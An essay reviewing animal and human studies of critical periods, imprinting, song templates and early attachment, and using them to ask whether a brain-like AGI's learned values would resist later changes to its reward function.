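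So early imprinting appears to keep a chick's capacity to learn open for longer, which is nearly the opposite of what the phrase "critical period" suggests. The window closes on day four for a chick raised in the dark. A chick with a mother or a ball has already had its rise in T3, which is why Salzen and Meyer's chicks could change their preference without an injection. If such a chick refuses a new object, the likely causes are avoidance, competition with the first object or a long first exposure.

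These experiments show that a hormone can reopen the opportunity to form a first attachment. They do not show that it can remove an existing one, and none of them tested whether it could help a chick lose a preference that had become hard to change.

The 2012 study also tested learning from reward, which imprinting experiments rarely do. Chicks had to learn that pecking a blue bead produced a drop of water and pecking a green one did not. Chicks that had imprinted or received T3 on day one made more correct choices on day four than chicks that had done neither. A rise in one hormone thus improved both imprinting and learning from reward. The equivalent in a machine would be a setting that affects how fast the system learns many things, without determining what it learns.

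#### How the hormone works

T3 acts too quickly in the chick to work by switching genes on or off, but how it acts is not settled. Inhibition seems to be part of the explanation, as it is in vision. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) linked two kinds of GABA receptor to the opening and closing of the chick's critical period. Saheki and colleagues reported that a drug that activates the GABA-B receptor let four-day-old chicks imprint, and that blocking the receptor impaired imprinting in one-day-old chicks.

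Saheki and colleagues bathed slices of chick brain in T3 and found that the hormone strengthened inhibition in the IMM and weakened one kind of excitation. It did not change how much connections strengthened after repeated stimulation. They had expected T3 to excite the IMM or make its connections easier to strengthen, and they suggest that it may instead briefly quieten the network. The concentration in the bath was several hundred times higher than the level that injections had produced in the blood of live chicks, so T3 may not have the same effects in the animal.

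Another way to reopen the critical period for imprinting is to stimulate mTORC1, a group of proteins that helps cells control how much new protein they make. *Regulation of filial imprinting and structural plasticity by mTORC1 in newborn chickens* reports that four-day-old chicks given a drug that stimulates mTORC1 imprinted on both sights and sounds. Thyroxine, which the brain converts to T3, stimulated mTORC1 in the IMM but not in the region that handles sounds, and it did not restore imprinting on sounds. Chicks therefore seem to have separate critical periods for sights and sounds, and a treatment that reopens one may not reopen the other.

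T3 also affects unlearned preferences. Day-old chicks prefer an object that changes speed to one that moves steadily, and this bias fades by day three. Lorenzi and colleagues restored it on day three with T3, but only in females; males given T3 showed no significant preference. Females given an inactive injection preferred the steadily moving object, possibly because the needle frightened them, which makes their comparison with the T3-treated females harder to interpret. If the bias and the capacity to learn return together, a late-imprinting chick would again be drawn towards things that move like animals.

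### A taste for music in mice

Mice normally choose a quiet shelter over one with music playing. In a study published in 2012, Eun-Jin Yang, Eric Lin and Takao Hensch used this to test whether a preference has a critical period. Mice that heard music between days 15 and 24 after birth came to prefer the shelter with music. The same exposure usually had no effect on adults.

A short course of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that also loosens the packing of DNA and so makes some genes easier to switch on, made adult mice behave like young ones. Deleting the Nogo receptor, which also keeps ocular dominance changeable, had the same effect. Music strongly activated two areas of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but only in mice whose preference could still change.

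The study by Yang, Lin and Hensch is the best evidence that the brakes on plasticity found in the visual system also act on preferences. It showed that adult mice can acquire a preference they would normally have to acquire in infancy. As in imprinting, the mice changed their preference through exposure, without being rewarded for choosing the music. But the preference for silence that they overcame was innate, so the study didn't test whether a preference learned early can be changed later. Such a test would start with mice that had learned to like music as pups and try to make them prefer silence again.

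Valproic acid has had one small trial of this kind in people. In 2013 Judit Gervain, Hensch and colleagues gave it to adult men who were learning to name musical notes by ear, a skill that people rarely acquire unless they start young. Those on the drug did better than those on a placebo, but the trial tested a skill rather than a preference.

### Social reward in mice

The mouse experiments on social reward are the closest parallel to the value function, because the animal learns that a place is good from what happens there. In the standard test, called social conditioned place preference, a mouse spends time with companions on one kind of bedding and time alone on another, and can then move freely between the two. If it spends more time on the bedding where it had company, it has learned to value that bedding.

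In 2019 Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins reported that young mice learn this readily, and that the effect peaks in adolescence and disappears in adulthood. A single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) brought it back, but according to *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment*, only when the mice received the drug with other mice present.

*Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, tested four more drugs. The researchers gave adult male mice a single injection at about 14 weeks of age and ran the test after various intervals. Mice given any of the drugs learned to prefer the social bedding when tested two days later, while mice given salt water did not. The effect lasted much longer with some drugs than with others.

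| Drug | Dose per kg of body weight | Latest test at which mice still learned | Earliest test at which they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 3 mg | 2 days | 1 week |
| Psilocybin | 0.3 mg | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| MDMA | 10 mg | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| LSD | 1 µg | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Ibogaine | 40 mg | 4 weeks | none found |

The order matches how long each drug's subjective effects last in people, from an hour or two for ketamine to as much as three days for ibogaine. Increasing the LSD dose fiftyfold did not keep the window open longer. Cocaine is strongly rewarding but did not open the window, so being rewarding is not enough for a drug to reopen it.

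Nardou and colleagues then looked at the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward. In young mice, the hormone oxytocin weakens certain connections there for a long time, but this effect normally disappears with age. The drugs restored the effect but did not change the strength of the connections by themselves. Nardou and colleagues call this metaplasticity, meaning a change in how easily connections strengthen or weaken. The same drugs had no effect on how much the mice came to like cocaine, so the window they opened did not extend to every kind of reward.

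No single receptor explains the results. Blocking the serotonin receptor through which LSD and psilocybin produce their psychedelic effects stopped those two drugs from reopening the critical period, but did not stop MDMA or ketamine. All the drugs do change the activity of genes for the extracellular matrix, the material between cells, which includes the perineuronal nets.

#### How closed was the window?

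The evidence has some weak points. Nardou and colleagues judged whether a group of treated mice looked young or adult by using a curve of social learning against age, fitted to the laboratory's earlier results. Age accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the scores. They also used a significance threshold of 10% to decide whether a group differed from adults, where most biologists would use 5%. Ibogaine at four weeks and psilocybin at one week met only the looser threshold, although direct comparisons of the mice before and after training gave clearer results.

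In *Establishment of a social conditioned place preference paradigm* (2022), a separate group, Harda, Chrószcz and colleagues, tested whether the window closes, using only female mice and no drugs. With the short procedure of one day in company and one day alone, eight-week-old females learned to prefer the social bedding and 14-week-old females did not, the same pattern the Johns Hopkins group found.

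Female mice aged 14 weeks did learn after six days of training, but only if they were sisters that had lived together since birth. Females from different litters did not find each other's company rewarding on this test, even after about eight weeks in the same cage.

Six days of training included three days with other mice. A temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would move its estimate 10% of the way to its final value after one such day and about 27% of the way after three. A test on a couple of dozen mice could easily miss the first change and detect the second. So the adult mice may have learned more slowly than young ones without having lost the ability. In Hinde and Bateson's terms, this looks like a sensitive period rather than a critical one.

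Extra training helped adult mice only when their companions were sisters. If adults differed from young mice only in learning more slowly, it should have helped with any companion, so company may have been less rewarding for mice from different litters. An adult mouse could therefore fail the short test because it learns less from a reward or because the reward is smaller. The oxytocin results favour the first explanation for the Johns Hopkins mice, but Harda and colleagues show that the outcome can depend on who the companion is. A designer who edited a reward function would want to know whether the learning rate or the reward had changed.

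### Reopening a window without erasing the past

The experiments on imprinting, music and social reward made it possible for animals to learn something new at an age when they usually couldn't. None of the experiments removed something an animal had learned early. In the social experiments, mice learned to associate bedding with company, and they didn't have to unlearn anything to do so.

The visual experiments come closer to reversing the effects of early experience, since treated rats recovered from an early deprivation. But even then, the cortex can retain changes from that experience. Sonja Hofer and colleagues closed one eye in mice for several days, let the cortex recover, and closed the eye again. The second shift in ocular dominance was faster than the first, even though recovery would have looked complete to someone measuring only the cortex's response to each eye. In adult mice,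 they found that dendritic spines that grew during the first closure remained after the eye reopened.

The best evidence for erasure comes from learned fear. In adult rats and mice, extinction usually leaves the old fear able to return, but in very young animals it seems to remove the fear permanently. The change happens at about the age when perineuronal nets form in the amygdala, a region needed for learned fear. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues broke down these nets in adult mice with the same enzyme that Pizzorusso had used. Extinction could then permanently remove fear that the mice learned after the treatment, but not fear they had learned before it.

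If learned values worked the same way, a treatment that reopened plasticity late would make what an animal learned afterward easier to undo, but not the values it already had. Designers who wanted to be able to erase an AGI's values would need to make them erasable before the AGI learned them.

In 2011 Nina Karpova and colleagues gave adult mice fluoxetine along with extinction training, and together these produced a lasting loss of a conditioned fear. Neither the drug nor the training did this alone. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* applies the same reasoning to people. It proposes that the drug puts the brain into an open state, and the therapy brings back a traumatic memory so that it can change in a setting that is now safe. The social reward experiments support this proposal only indirectly, because the mice in them had no bad memory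 to revise.

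## Whether early experience sets a value or the reward itself

The argument from animals to a brain-like AGI depends on reward having shaped the animals' early preferences. Researchers rarely gave the birds a reward or withheld one, so most of the experiments so far don't test this. If reward trained a preference, the preference should fade when the reward stops, unless something prevents the animal from finding out that it has stopped. But if early experience changed what the animal finds rewarding, its preference still matches its rewards, and later learning has nothing to correct.

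### Learning by exposure

Lorenz believed that birds imprint without any reward, and the psychologist Wladyslaw Sluckin developed this into a theory he called exposure learning. A chick near a conspicuous object learns what it looks like, then stays close to it because it is familiar and avoids unfamiliar things. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* similarly describes imprinting as the result of brief exposure that need not be followed by any predictable consequence.

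Chicks do learn what an object looks like in this way. Bolhuis cites experiments in which chicks had to tell two objects apart to get food. Chicks that had imprinted on one of the objects learned faster than chicks that had seen neither. Chantrey found in 1972 that this advantage remained even when approaching the familiar object brought no food, so the chicks were not just going to the object they liked. But in an earlier experiment by Kovach and colleagues, only chicks that had approached the object during imprinting did better than chicks that had never imprinted, though those that stayed away had presumably seen it for just as long.

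Hess had proposed a "law of effort", by which a bird becomes more attached the harder it works to follow. In 1974 Bateson and Jaeckel found only a weak correlation between how actively chicks approached an object in training and how strongly they later preferred it, so effort is not the main cause of attachment.

Exposure learning explains how a chick comes to recognise an object, but not why a familiar object attracts it. Sluckin's theory simply assumes that young birds like familiar things. In reinforcement learning, an innate liking of this kind is part of the reward function, so a theory meant to explain imprinting without reward may still include a reward.

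### Movement as a built-in reward

Howard Hoffman thought that ducklings imprint by classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Hoffman and Ratner found that newly hatched ducklings kept making distress calls beside a still object but stopped when it moved. After enough time with the moving object, they were quiet beside it even when it was still. In Hoffman's theory, movement corresponds to the food, and the object's colour and shape correspond to the signal. His later summary, *Imprinting*, attributes the duckling's comfort to endorphins, the brain's own opiates, which the sight of the object gradually comes to release.

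If Hoffman was right, reward trains a duckling's attachment much as it trains the estimates in the temporal-difference rule. Ducklings should then need movement to become attached, and the attachment should fade if the movement stops permanently.

Eiserer (1980), in *Development of filial attachment to static visual features of an imprinting object*, tested both predictions using a panel with three small coloured lights. Thirteen newly hatched ducklings had four 15-minute sessions with the panel. One group saw the lights move in a brightly lit box, another saw them stay still in the same box, and a third saw them stay still in a dim box, where they stood out. Eiserer then tested every duckling with still lights in the bright box. Four of the five that had seen moving lights approached them, as did three of the four from the dim box, but none of the four that had seen still lights in the bright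 box did so regularly. Movement may therefore help mainly by making an object conspicuous.

Eiserer then gave six of the attached ducklings 40 more sessions with still lights in the bright box, the conditions that had produced no attachment in the first experiment. These sessions totaled 600 minutes, ten times as long as the original exposure, and the ducklings' approach to the lights did not weaken. The groups were too small to reveal a modest decline, though large enough to reveal a complete loss.

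A supporter of Hoffman's theory could reply that conspicuousness is itself a built-in reward. Eiserer objects that the list of such rewards would keep growing, since it probably already includes movement, flicker, natural sounds and some kinds of touch. He prefers the simpler idea that ducklings become attached to what is familiar, because a familiar thing can't become unfamiliar again unless the duckling forgets it. But a long list is a problem only if animals have few innate drives, and Byrnes thinks the brain has a great many.

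### The object as its own reward

Bateson and Ellen Reese tested whether a conspicuous object is rewarding to a bird that has not yet imprinted. They took domestic chicks and wild mallard ducklings from a dark incubator and gave them a pedal that turned on a flashing, rotating light. According to Bateson, the birds quickly learned to press the pedal. They had no attachment to the light yet, so it must have been rewarding already. Age and earlier experience affected how well chicks learned to press the pedal in the same way that they affect imprinting.

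The object is also rewarding after imprinting. An abstract on Behaviorist Book Club describes imprinted ducklings that learned to peck a pole for a brief look at their object, much as an animal would work for food or water. Consistent with this, Bolhuis, de Vos and Kruijt suggested in 1990 that a conspicuous object is rewarding in itself whenever a young bird sees it.

If so, a familiar object should block attachment to a new one. De Vos and Bolhuis tested this by housing chicks with two red cylinders or two yellow ones for six days, then giving every chick one yellow and one blue cylinder for seven days. The chicks that already knew the yellow cylinder became less attached to the blue one than the chicks that had lived with red cylinders did, as expected from blocking.

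Van Kampen repeated the result with the colours balanced between groups, but then came to doubt it. In a similar experiment in which chicks met both objects at the start, about half became attached to one and half to the other. This suggested that each chick had looked at only one object, so van Kampen and de Vos later placed their objects closer together. They found clear blocking in only one of two groups. Even clear blocking couldn't settle whether chicks learn from reward, because Bateson's competitive exclusion model predicts blocking without reward.

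Eiserer could test for extinction by withholding movement. But if the object itself is the reward, an experimenter can't show it to a bird without rewarding the bird. Bolhuis concludes that nobody could then measure extinction in imprinting.

A duckling that never tires of its object might have a learned value that no longer changes, or it might get a new reward each time it looks. Both would produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to block the reward inside the bird while the object stayed in view, perhaps with a drug that blocks endorphins, if Hoffman was right that they provide the reward. If the attachment faded over many sessions, the object had been supplying reward each time.

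The theories are compatible if each describes a different part of the process. A conspicuous object rewards a young bird from the start, so the bird stays close and learns what the object looks like. After that, anything that matches its memory of the object is rewarding. Salzen's proposal that a bird compares what it sees with a neural model of the familiar object is similar. This account explains why ducklings work to see the object and why they stay attached to it when it stops moving, though no experiment has ruled out the alternatives.

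### Rat pups that approach an odour paired with shock

Researchers have trained infant rats with conventional rewards and punishments, which they haven't done with most imprinted birds. Newborn rats can't see or hear, and they find their mother by smell, having to learn her odour. Opendak and Sullivan (2016) describe in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment produces distinctive infant trauma* how easily experimenters can substitute another odour. If an experimenter pairs an odour such as peppermint with milk, warmth or stroking, a pup comes to prefer that odour and will even attach to a nipple that carries it.

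This looks like ordinary learning from reward, except that electric shock can have the same effect. Until about nine days after birth, a pup that smells an odour while receiving a mild shock later approaches the odour. Regina Sullivan and her colleagues reported this in 2000 in *Good memories of bad events in infancy*. From about day 10, the same treatment makes a pup avoid the odour and freeze when it smells it. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* reports that silencing the amygdala during the pairing prevents these older pups from learning to avoid the odour.

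Opendak and Sullivan trace the young pups' behaviour to noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases when an animal is aroused. In older rats, the cells that supply it soon reduce their own activity, but in young pups they don't, so the part of the brain that first processes smells receives a large amount. An odour that coincides with this much noradrenaline becomes attractive to the pup. Pups also have little of the stress hormone corticosterone in their first days, and the amygdala seems to need it to learn fear.

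At the age when the change occurs, what pups learn depends on whether their mother is present. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* reports that pups trained alone learned to avoid the odour, while pups trained with their mother learned to prefer it. Her presence lowered their corticosterone. When the experimenters restored the hormone, even in the amygdala alone, pups learned to avoid the odour with her there.

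*Early Life Trauma and Attachment* explains the early preference as an adaptation. A pup depends on its mother to survive, so it has to attach to her whether she brings pleasure or pain. By day 10 it is starting to leave the nest and needs to learn what is dangerous outside.

The temporal-difference rule makes the wrong prediction for young pups if shock counts as a negative reward. One repair is to treat shock as a positive reward when training odour preferences until about day 10, and as a negative one afterwards. Another is to assume that young pups learn from arousal, whether its cause is pleasant or painful. In both cases, knowing that an animal dislikes pain isn't enough to predict which odours it will come to like.

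In the first case, the change at day 10 resembles a reward edit, because the same event starts to produce the opposite preference. It would therefore be useful to know what happens to an odour preference learned before the change. Yannick Sevelinges, Sullivan and colleagues paired an odour with shock every day from day 8 to day 12, then repeated the procedure when the rats were adults. In 2007 they reported that these rats learned less fear than usual and had less activity in the amygdala.

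In 2011 the same group found that adult rats with this history showed what researchers treat as signs of depression, such as giving up sooner in a tank of water. They behaved more normally when the odour from their infancy was present. The odour seems to have kept some ability to comfort them long after they had begun to learn fear from shock.

These results suggest that an early preference can outlast a change in the learning rule, but the evidence is indirect. The rats' training ran across the change at day 10, so they may have learned under both rules. Early shock also altered the amygdala, which could have weakened their fear learning even if they had no preference for the odour.

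### Suckling odours and adult mating

In 1986 Thomas Fillion and Elliott Blass tested whether an odour from infancy affects a male rat's sexual behaviour. They put citral, a lemon scent, on mother rats' nipples and around their vaginas while the pups were suckling. After weaning, the male pups were not exposed to citral or females until they were sexually mature. These males ejaculated more quickly with a receptive female that smelled of citral than with one that did not.

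Suckling brings milk and warmth, so reward could have trained this preference. But the pups might also have learned it without those rewards, as young pups can learn to prefer an odour paired with shock. As with Lorenz's Muscovy drake, the males began to show sexual behaviour long after they had first encountered what aroused them.

Fillion and Blass's result is weak evidence for lock-in because the males had no contrary experience between suckling and the adult test. Male rats can also learn a similar preference as adults. After Tod Kippin, James Pfaus and colleagues let males mate repeatedly with almond-scented females, the males tended to ejaculate with almond-scented females when they had a choice. Fillion and Blass didn't test whether that kind of experience would reverse a preference learned from suckling. If it would, the preference from suckling is an ordinary learned value that nobody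 had tried to change.

### The song a finch copies

Song learning in birds is the clearest case of an early memory becoming part of the reward. According to an essay on Byrnes's ideas in the magazine Asterisk, a young bird listens to an adult tutor and stores a memory of his song, called a template. The bird then practises thousands of times, and its brain compares each attempt with the template and produces a signal that reflects the error.

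White-crowned sparrows must hear themselves sing to reproduce a tutor's song. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi reported that the birds developed abnormal songs if he deafened them after they had heard a tutor but before they had begun to sing. They could no longer compare their own singing with their memory of the tutor's song.

In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in adult zebra finches as they sang. The researchers played a distorting sound over one chosen syllable in some songs but not others, to make it seem badly sung. Neurons that send dopamine to a part of the brain needed for song learning fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, they fired more at the moment the distortion would have occurred. The birds received no food or water for singing well. The signal behaves like the bracketed part of the temporal-difference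 rule, with the quality of the song as the reward.

Gadagkar's laboratory later studied young finches that were still learning to sing, without distorting what they heard. In 2025 Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues reported that dopamine rose when a young bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version than its recent attempts had been, and fell when the syllable was further away. These dopamine changes also predicted how the bird's song would change. This is good evidence that the bird uses dopamine to teach itself. The standard it uses is less certain. An adult finch might compare its song with its tutor's or with its own established version.

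#### Training against the template

In 2007, Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard trained adult Bengalese finches to change the pitch of one syllable in their song. A computer measured the syllable's pitch and played a burst of noise whenever it fell on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds learned to shift the pitch to avoid the noise. When Tumer and Brainard turned the noise off, the pitch went back towards its original value.

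A learner that cared only about avoiding the noise would have had no reason to return to its old pitch, because without the noise every pitch was equally good, so something else must have favoured the old one. It could have been a motor habit, but there is some evidence that it was a stored memory of the sound. In 2014 Alessandro Canopoli and colleagues damaged a higher auditory region in zebra finches and found that the birds could still shift their pitch to avoid noise but had trouble returning to the original.

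Anthony Leonardo and Konishi disrupted the whole song instead of one syllable. In 1999 they reported that adult zebra finches slowly lost their normal songs when the experimenters kept interfering with what the birds heard of their own singing. The finches stuttered and dropped or distorted syllables. After the interference stopped, they gradually recovered their original songs, so the standard they used to correct their singing had survived.

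The template itself can change for a while. Lucy Eales found in 1985 that male zebra finches separated from their fathers at 35 days copied a later tutor, while those that stayed until day 65 kept their fathers' songs. Some other species, such as canaries, keep changing their songs as adults. According to the same essay in Asterisk, a male finch's brain suppresses the error signals while he sings to a female, so the template affects learning more in some situations than in others.

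### A learned value and a template

The temporal-difference rule shows why a template resists retraining. When designers change the reward for a situation, an ordinary learned value moves towards the new reward with every visit. With a template, the reward r for a situation x includes an early memory, m:

r(x) = k × match(x, m)

Here match(x, m) measures how closely the situation resembles the memory, and k sets how strongly the learner cares about the resemblance. If nothing else follows x, V(x) settles at k × match(x, m). More visits then produce no prediction error, so V(x) stays the same. The learner could have a high learning rate, no fear of novelty and unlimited experience and still keep its preference, because the preference is correct by its own reward function.

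A template can lose its influence if something changes k or m, or if another reward outweighs it. The shocks that turned ducklings away from their imprinted object may have outweighed the template. Salzen and Meyer's chicks, which spent three days with a second ball, may have added a second memory. If imprinting works like this, more exposure can change a preference that ordinary rewards would not change. An animal can also have a template without losing any ability to learn.

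Forced exposure without outside reward can help distinguish a learned value from a template. A learned value should fade, as a dog's salivation does when the food stops coming, while a template should sustain the preference. The mice that came to prefer bedding where they had spent time with companions had learned to value it, because bedding isn't rewarding in itself. Eiserer's ducklings, which stayed attached to still lights for 600 minutes, seem more likely to have had a template. The test can mislead if a learned value fades very slowly, or if there is an outside reward the experimenter doesn't know about.

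By this standard, imprinting is poor evidence that values trained by reward become fixed. Fillion and Blass's rats fit the idea better because they had milk and warmth while they learned the odour, but Fillion and Blass did not try to retrain the males. The zebra finches in the mating experiments are an intermediate case. Nestlings that got more food from their foster parents later preferred the foster species more strongly, but the food may have strengthened a memory that they would have formed anyway.

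### Whether a reward function can be learned

Byrnes treats the reward function as an input to learning that is not itself learned, although he allows that someone could put a separate learning algorithm inside it. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that much of the reward function is learned. He uses "reward function" to mean the numbers a planner attaches to outcomes when it compares possible actions. Some outcomes, such as food, have a positive number from birth, while others start at zero and acquire a value through experience.

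His main evidence is a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill, and they stopped wanting it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They seemed to want the cue for its own sake, since the sugar water it had predicted was now unpleasant.

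In a related experiment reported in 1980, Robert Rescorla taught rats that a cue predicted food, then that a tone predicted the cue. After he made the food less valuable, the rats stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. A value two steps away from an innate reward can thus outlast a change in that reward, at least for a time.

To explain these results, Rigoli proposes that the rat first learns a value for the cue by something like the temporal-difference rule, then treats that stored value as a reward when it plans. In Byrnes's terms, the cue has an outdated learned value, and no learned reward function is needed. The temporal-difference rule already lets one learned value train another through the term γV(s′), which is how a tone could take its value from a cue.

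Much of this disagreement is about what to call a reward. Rigoli accepts that animals gradually stop working for an acquired reward if it keeps appearing without an innate one. Learned values behave this way, so the rat's cue belongs in a different category from the finch's song, even though his theory could call both rewards. Designers face a practical difficulty because a learned value can train other learned values before anyone changes the original reward. After that change, the system might have to revisit each of them to find out that it is no longer worth anything.

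Rigoli also cites research finding that people acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. He takes this as a hint that acquired rewards resist change later in life, though he accepts that radical changes of circumstance may alter them. But people's surroundings also tend to stay similar, so the same friends, family and institutions may keep rewarding the same values. These studies don't show whether people would keep the values if that support disappeared.

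The finch's template is an example of a learning process inside the reward function, which Byrnes allows for. A finch's genes can't specify which song its father will sing, so they can only make the bird store a song and value its own singing by how well it matches. Similarly, no innate human circuit could recognise ideas such as friendship or respect in advance. Asterisk describes Byrnes's proposed solution, a set of learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict an innate reaction, such as laughing or flinching, from whatever the person is thinking about. The innate part of the brain can then use these predictions to help decide what to reward.

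To have drives that involve learned concepts, a brain-like AGI will probably need similar circuits. Whether editing its reward function then works would depend on whether those circuits keep learning. If they do, they behave like learned values and can adjust to the new reward function. If their training stops early, they become templates, and the system will keep rewarding itself by the old standard even after its designers change the rest of the code.

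## What early care fixes in monkeys and people

Most of the experiments on birds and rats changed whom or what a young animal met. In the 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin instead raised rhesus monkeys in total social isolation. Each infant lived alone from birth in a closed chamber where it could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey.

Monkeys that left the chamber after six months rocked, clasped themselves and huddled in corners, and hardly played with other young monkeys. As adults they behaved abnormally in sex, in fights and towards their own infants. Isolation that began after 18 months did not have these effects, according to a Columbia University lecture slide, so the damage seems to depend on age. Zhang (2017) notes in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* that the experiments were controversial,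 and suggests that ethical rules would now forbid them.

An isolated monkey may avoid company because avoidance has become a fixed value, because nothing has yet contradicted its fear, or because its ability to learn is damaged. Attempts to treat these monkeys give some evidence about which explanation is right.

### Treatments that failed

Most attempts to reverse the effects of isolation failed, according to *Monkey Psychiatrists*, a paper from Harlow's group. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes several of these attempts. In one, pairs of monkeys that had been isolated for six months spent time every day for eight months in a playroom with pairs of normal monkeys of the same age. The normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation, and the isolated monkeys stayed behind on almost every measure of social behaviour. From about the fifth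 month, though, the isolated monkeys began to play with each other. Monkeys that had spent a year in isolation showed no such recovery.

These isolates had good reason to avoid normal monkeys, and a temporal-difference learner in their place would have kept avoiding them too. The treatment never made being with normal monkeys rewarding, so it couldn't show whether the isolates' values would change if the rewards did.

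Four other isolates got a heated, cloth-covered dummy, which Harlow called a surrogate mother. Within days they were clinging to it, and they rocked and huddled less. When the experimenters housed them in pairs two weeks later, the monkeys started to play and explore almost at once. But their play was clumsy and had not improved much after six months.

Some isolated females recovered in a different way after becoming mothers, which the experimenters hadn't planned. Most isolated mothers ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed them. The surviving infants kept trying to cling to their mothers for months. From the fourth month, infants that had managed to get hold of their mothers received less punishment than the infants of normal mothers. The mothers of these infants cared adequately or well for their later infants, but their own sexual behaviour did not recover. Most of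 the females that had ignored or abused their first infant for six months treated later ones just as badly.

Harlow and Suomi think some mothers gave in because their infants persisted. The infants' clinging resembles the forced exposure that led Hoffman's ducklings to accept a strange object. But nobody assigned persistent infants to some mothers and passive ones to others, so the mothers that gave in may have been less damaged to begin with.

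### Recovery with younger companions

Harlow and Suomi concluded that a good companion for an isolated monkey would seek contact without attacking and would play in more complex ways as it grew. A normal rhesus infant of three or four months does both. So they put four males that had spent their first six months in isolation with four "therapists", normal females aged three months.

The eight monkeys lived in separate quarters of two large cages. After two weeks of observation, each isolate could mix with the therapist next door for two hours a day, three days a week, for a month. Pairs of isolates then met pairs of therapists in a playroom. Over the next 20 weeks, the experimenters held more playroom sessions and fewer cage sessions.

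The isolates at first huddled in a corner, and the therapists came over and clung to them. Within a week in the cages, the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were playing. In the playroom, both changes took about a month. Rocking and other repetitive movements were near normal levels by the fourth month of treatment, and self-clasping and huddling by the sixth. At a year old, the isolates explored, moved around and played about as often as the therapists.

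Play in the playroom recovered less fully than contact did, although Harlow and Suomi called it "very satisfactory". Their results end when the animals were about a year old, too young to show whether they would mate normally. Sexual behaviour was among the behaviours that isolation had damaged most in earlier animals. They also had only four isolates, which they compared with the therapists and earlier isolates instead of raising an untreated group alongside them.

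Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and roll, while young females mostly chase each other without much contact. The therapists were all female and played only female games, but by the last sessions the isolates were mostly playing like males. They can't have learned this just by copying the therapists. A likely explanation is that they had an innate liking for rough play that survived isolation, and they needed only a willing partner to express it. If so, the treatment let the monkeys discover what they were already disposed to enjoy, without having to instill the missing value.

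### How late a monkey can recover

Melinda Novak and Harlow later achieved similar results with monkeys that had been isolated for a year, according to *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*. Monkeys isolated for a year in earlier work had not recovered among normal monkeys of their own age, so whether early damage looks permanent can depend on the choice of companion.

Adults seem to recover less. In *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey*, Strongin, Gluck and Frank (1977) housed one female, about 11 years old, with a three-month-old infant for 20 weeks. She had spent her first nine months in isolation and had lived alone ever since. Social behaviour rose from 0.7% of what she did in the first four weeks to 16.6% in the last four. She slept beside the infant and groomed it in a rudimentary way. But slapping herself, biting herself and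 similar behaviours did not decline significantly.

Her new behaviour carried over to an unfamiliar infant, but not to adults. When Strongin and colleagues moved her in with six other adult isolates, she showed no social behaviour for two weeks and was still avoiding them months later. Bouton and Bolles's rats also showed learning that was tied to its setting, losing their fear in one chamber but not in the other. The monkey's avoidance may have been sensible, though, because the other isolates could be aggressive.

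In an earlier case, a 15-year-old male that had grown up able to see and hear other monkeys but not touch them lived with an infant for seven months. He too became more sociable but kept biting and slapping himself. Strongin and colleagues think that habits built up over years need direct treatment. Two animals are too few to tell how much of the habits' persistence is due to age and how much to years of practice.

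Early rearing can also affect health. Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012), in *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, analysed the records of 231 rhesus monkeys that experimenters had randomly assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with other infants, or with a surrogate and some contact with other infants. The monkeys that grew up without mothers had worse health, and a normal social life later did not make up for it. Social behaviour may recover better than health does. Orphaned chimpanzees living in family groups at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia, show no lasting social effect of their early trauma, according to *Early Trauma Leaves No Social Signature in Sanctuary-Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. But some of them may have lost their mothers after the age when attachment normally forms.

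### The Bucharest trial

Thousands of children in Romania grew up in state institutions. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, studied institutions with about twelve children to each caregiver. It is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care.

*Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers screened 187 children and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as fetal alcohol syndrome. Of the other 136, who were 6 to 30 months old, half went to foster families that the project paid and supported, and half stayed in institutional care. The researchers assigned the children by drawing names from a hat, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. They also recruited 72 children who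 lived with their own families.

Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, who ran the project, write in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (2019) that infants normally form attachments to particular caregivers by seven to nine months. The children were 22 months old on average when they joined, so most of those who became attached to a foster parent did so much later than usual.

Anna Smyke and colleagues reported in 2010 that about half of the children assigned to foster care were securely attached to their caregiver at 42 months, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to stay where they were and about two-thirds of children who had always lived with their families. Children who moved to foster care before 24 months were more likely to be securely attached than those who moved later, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of such studies.

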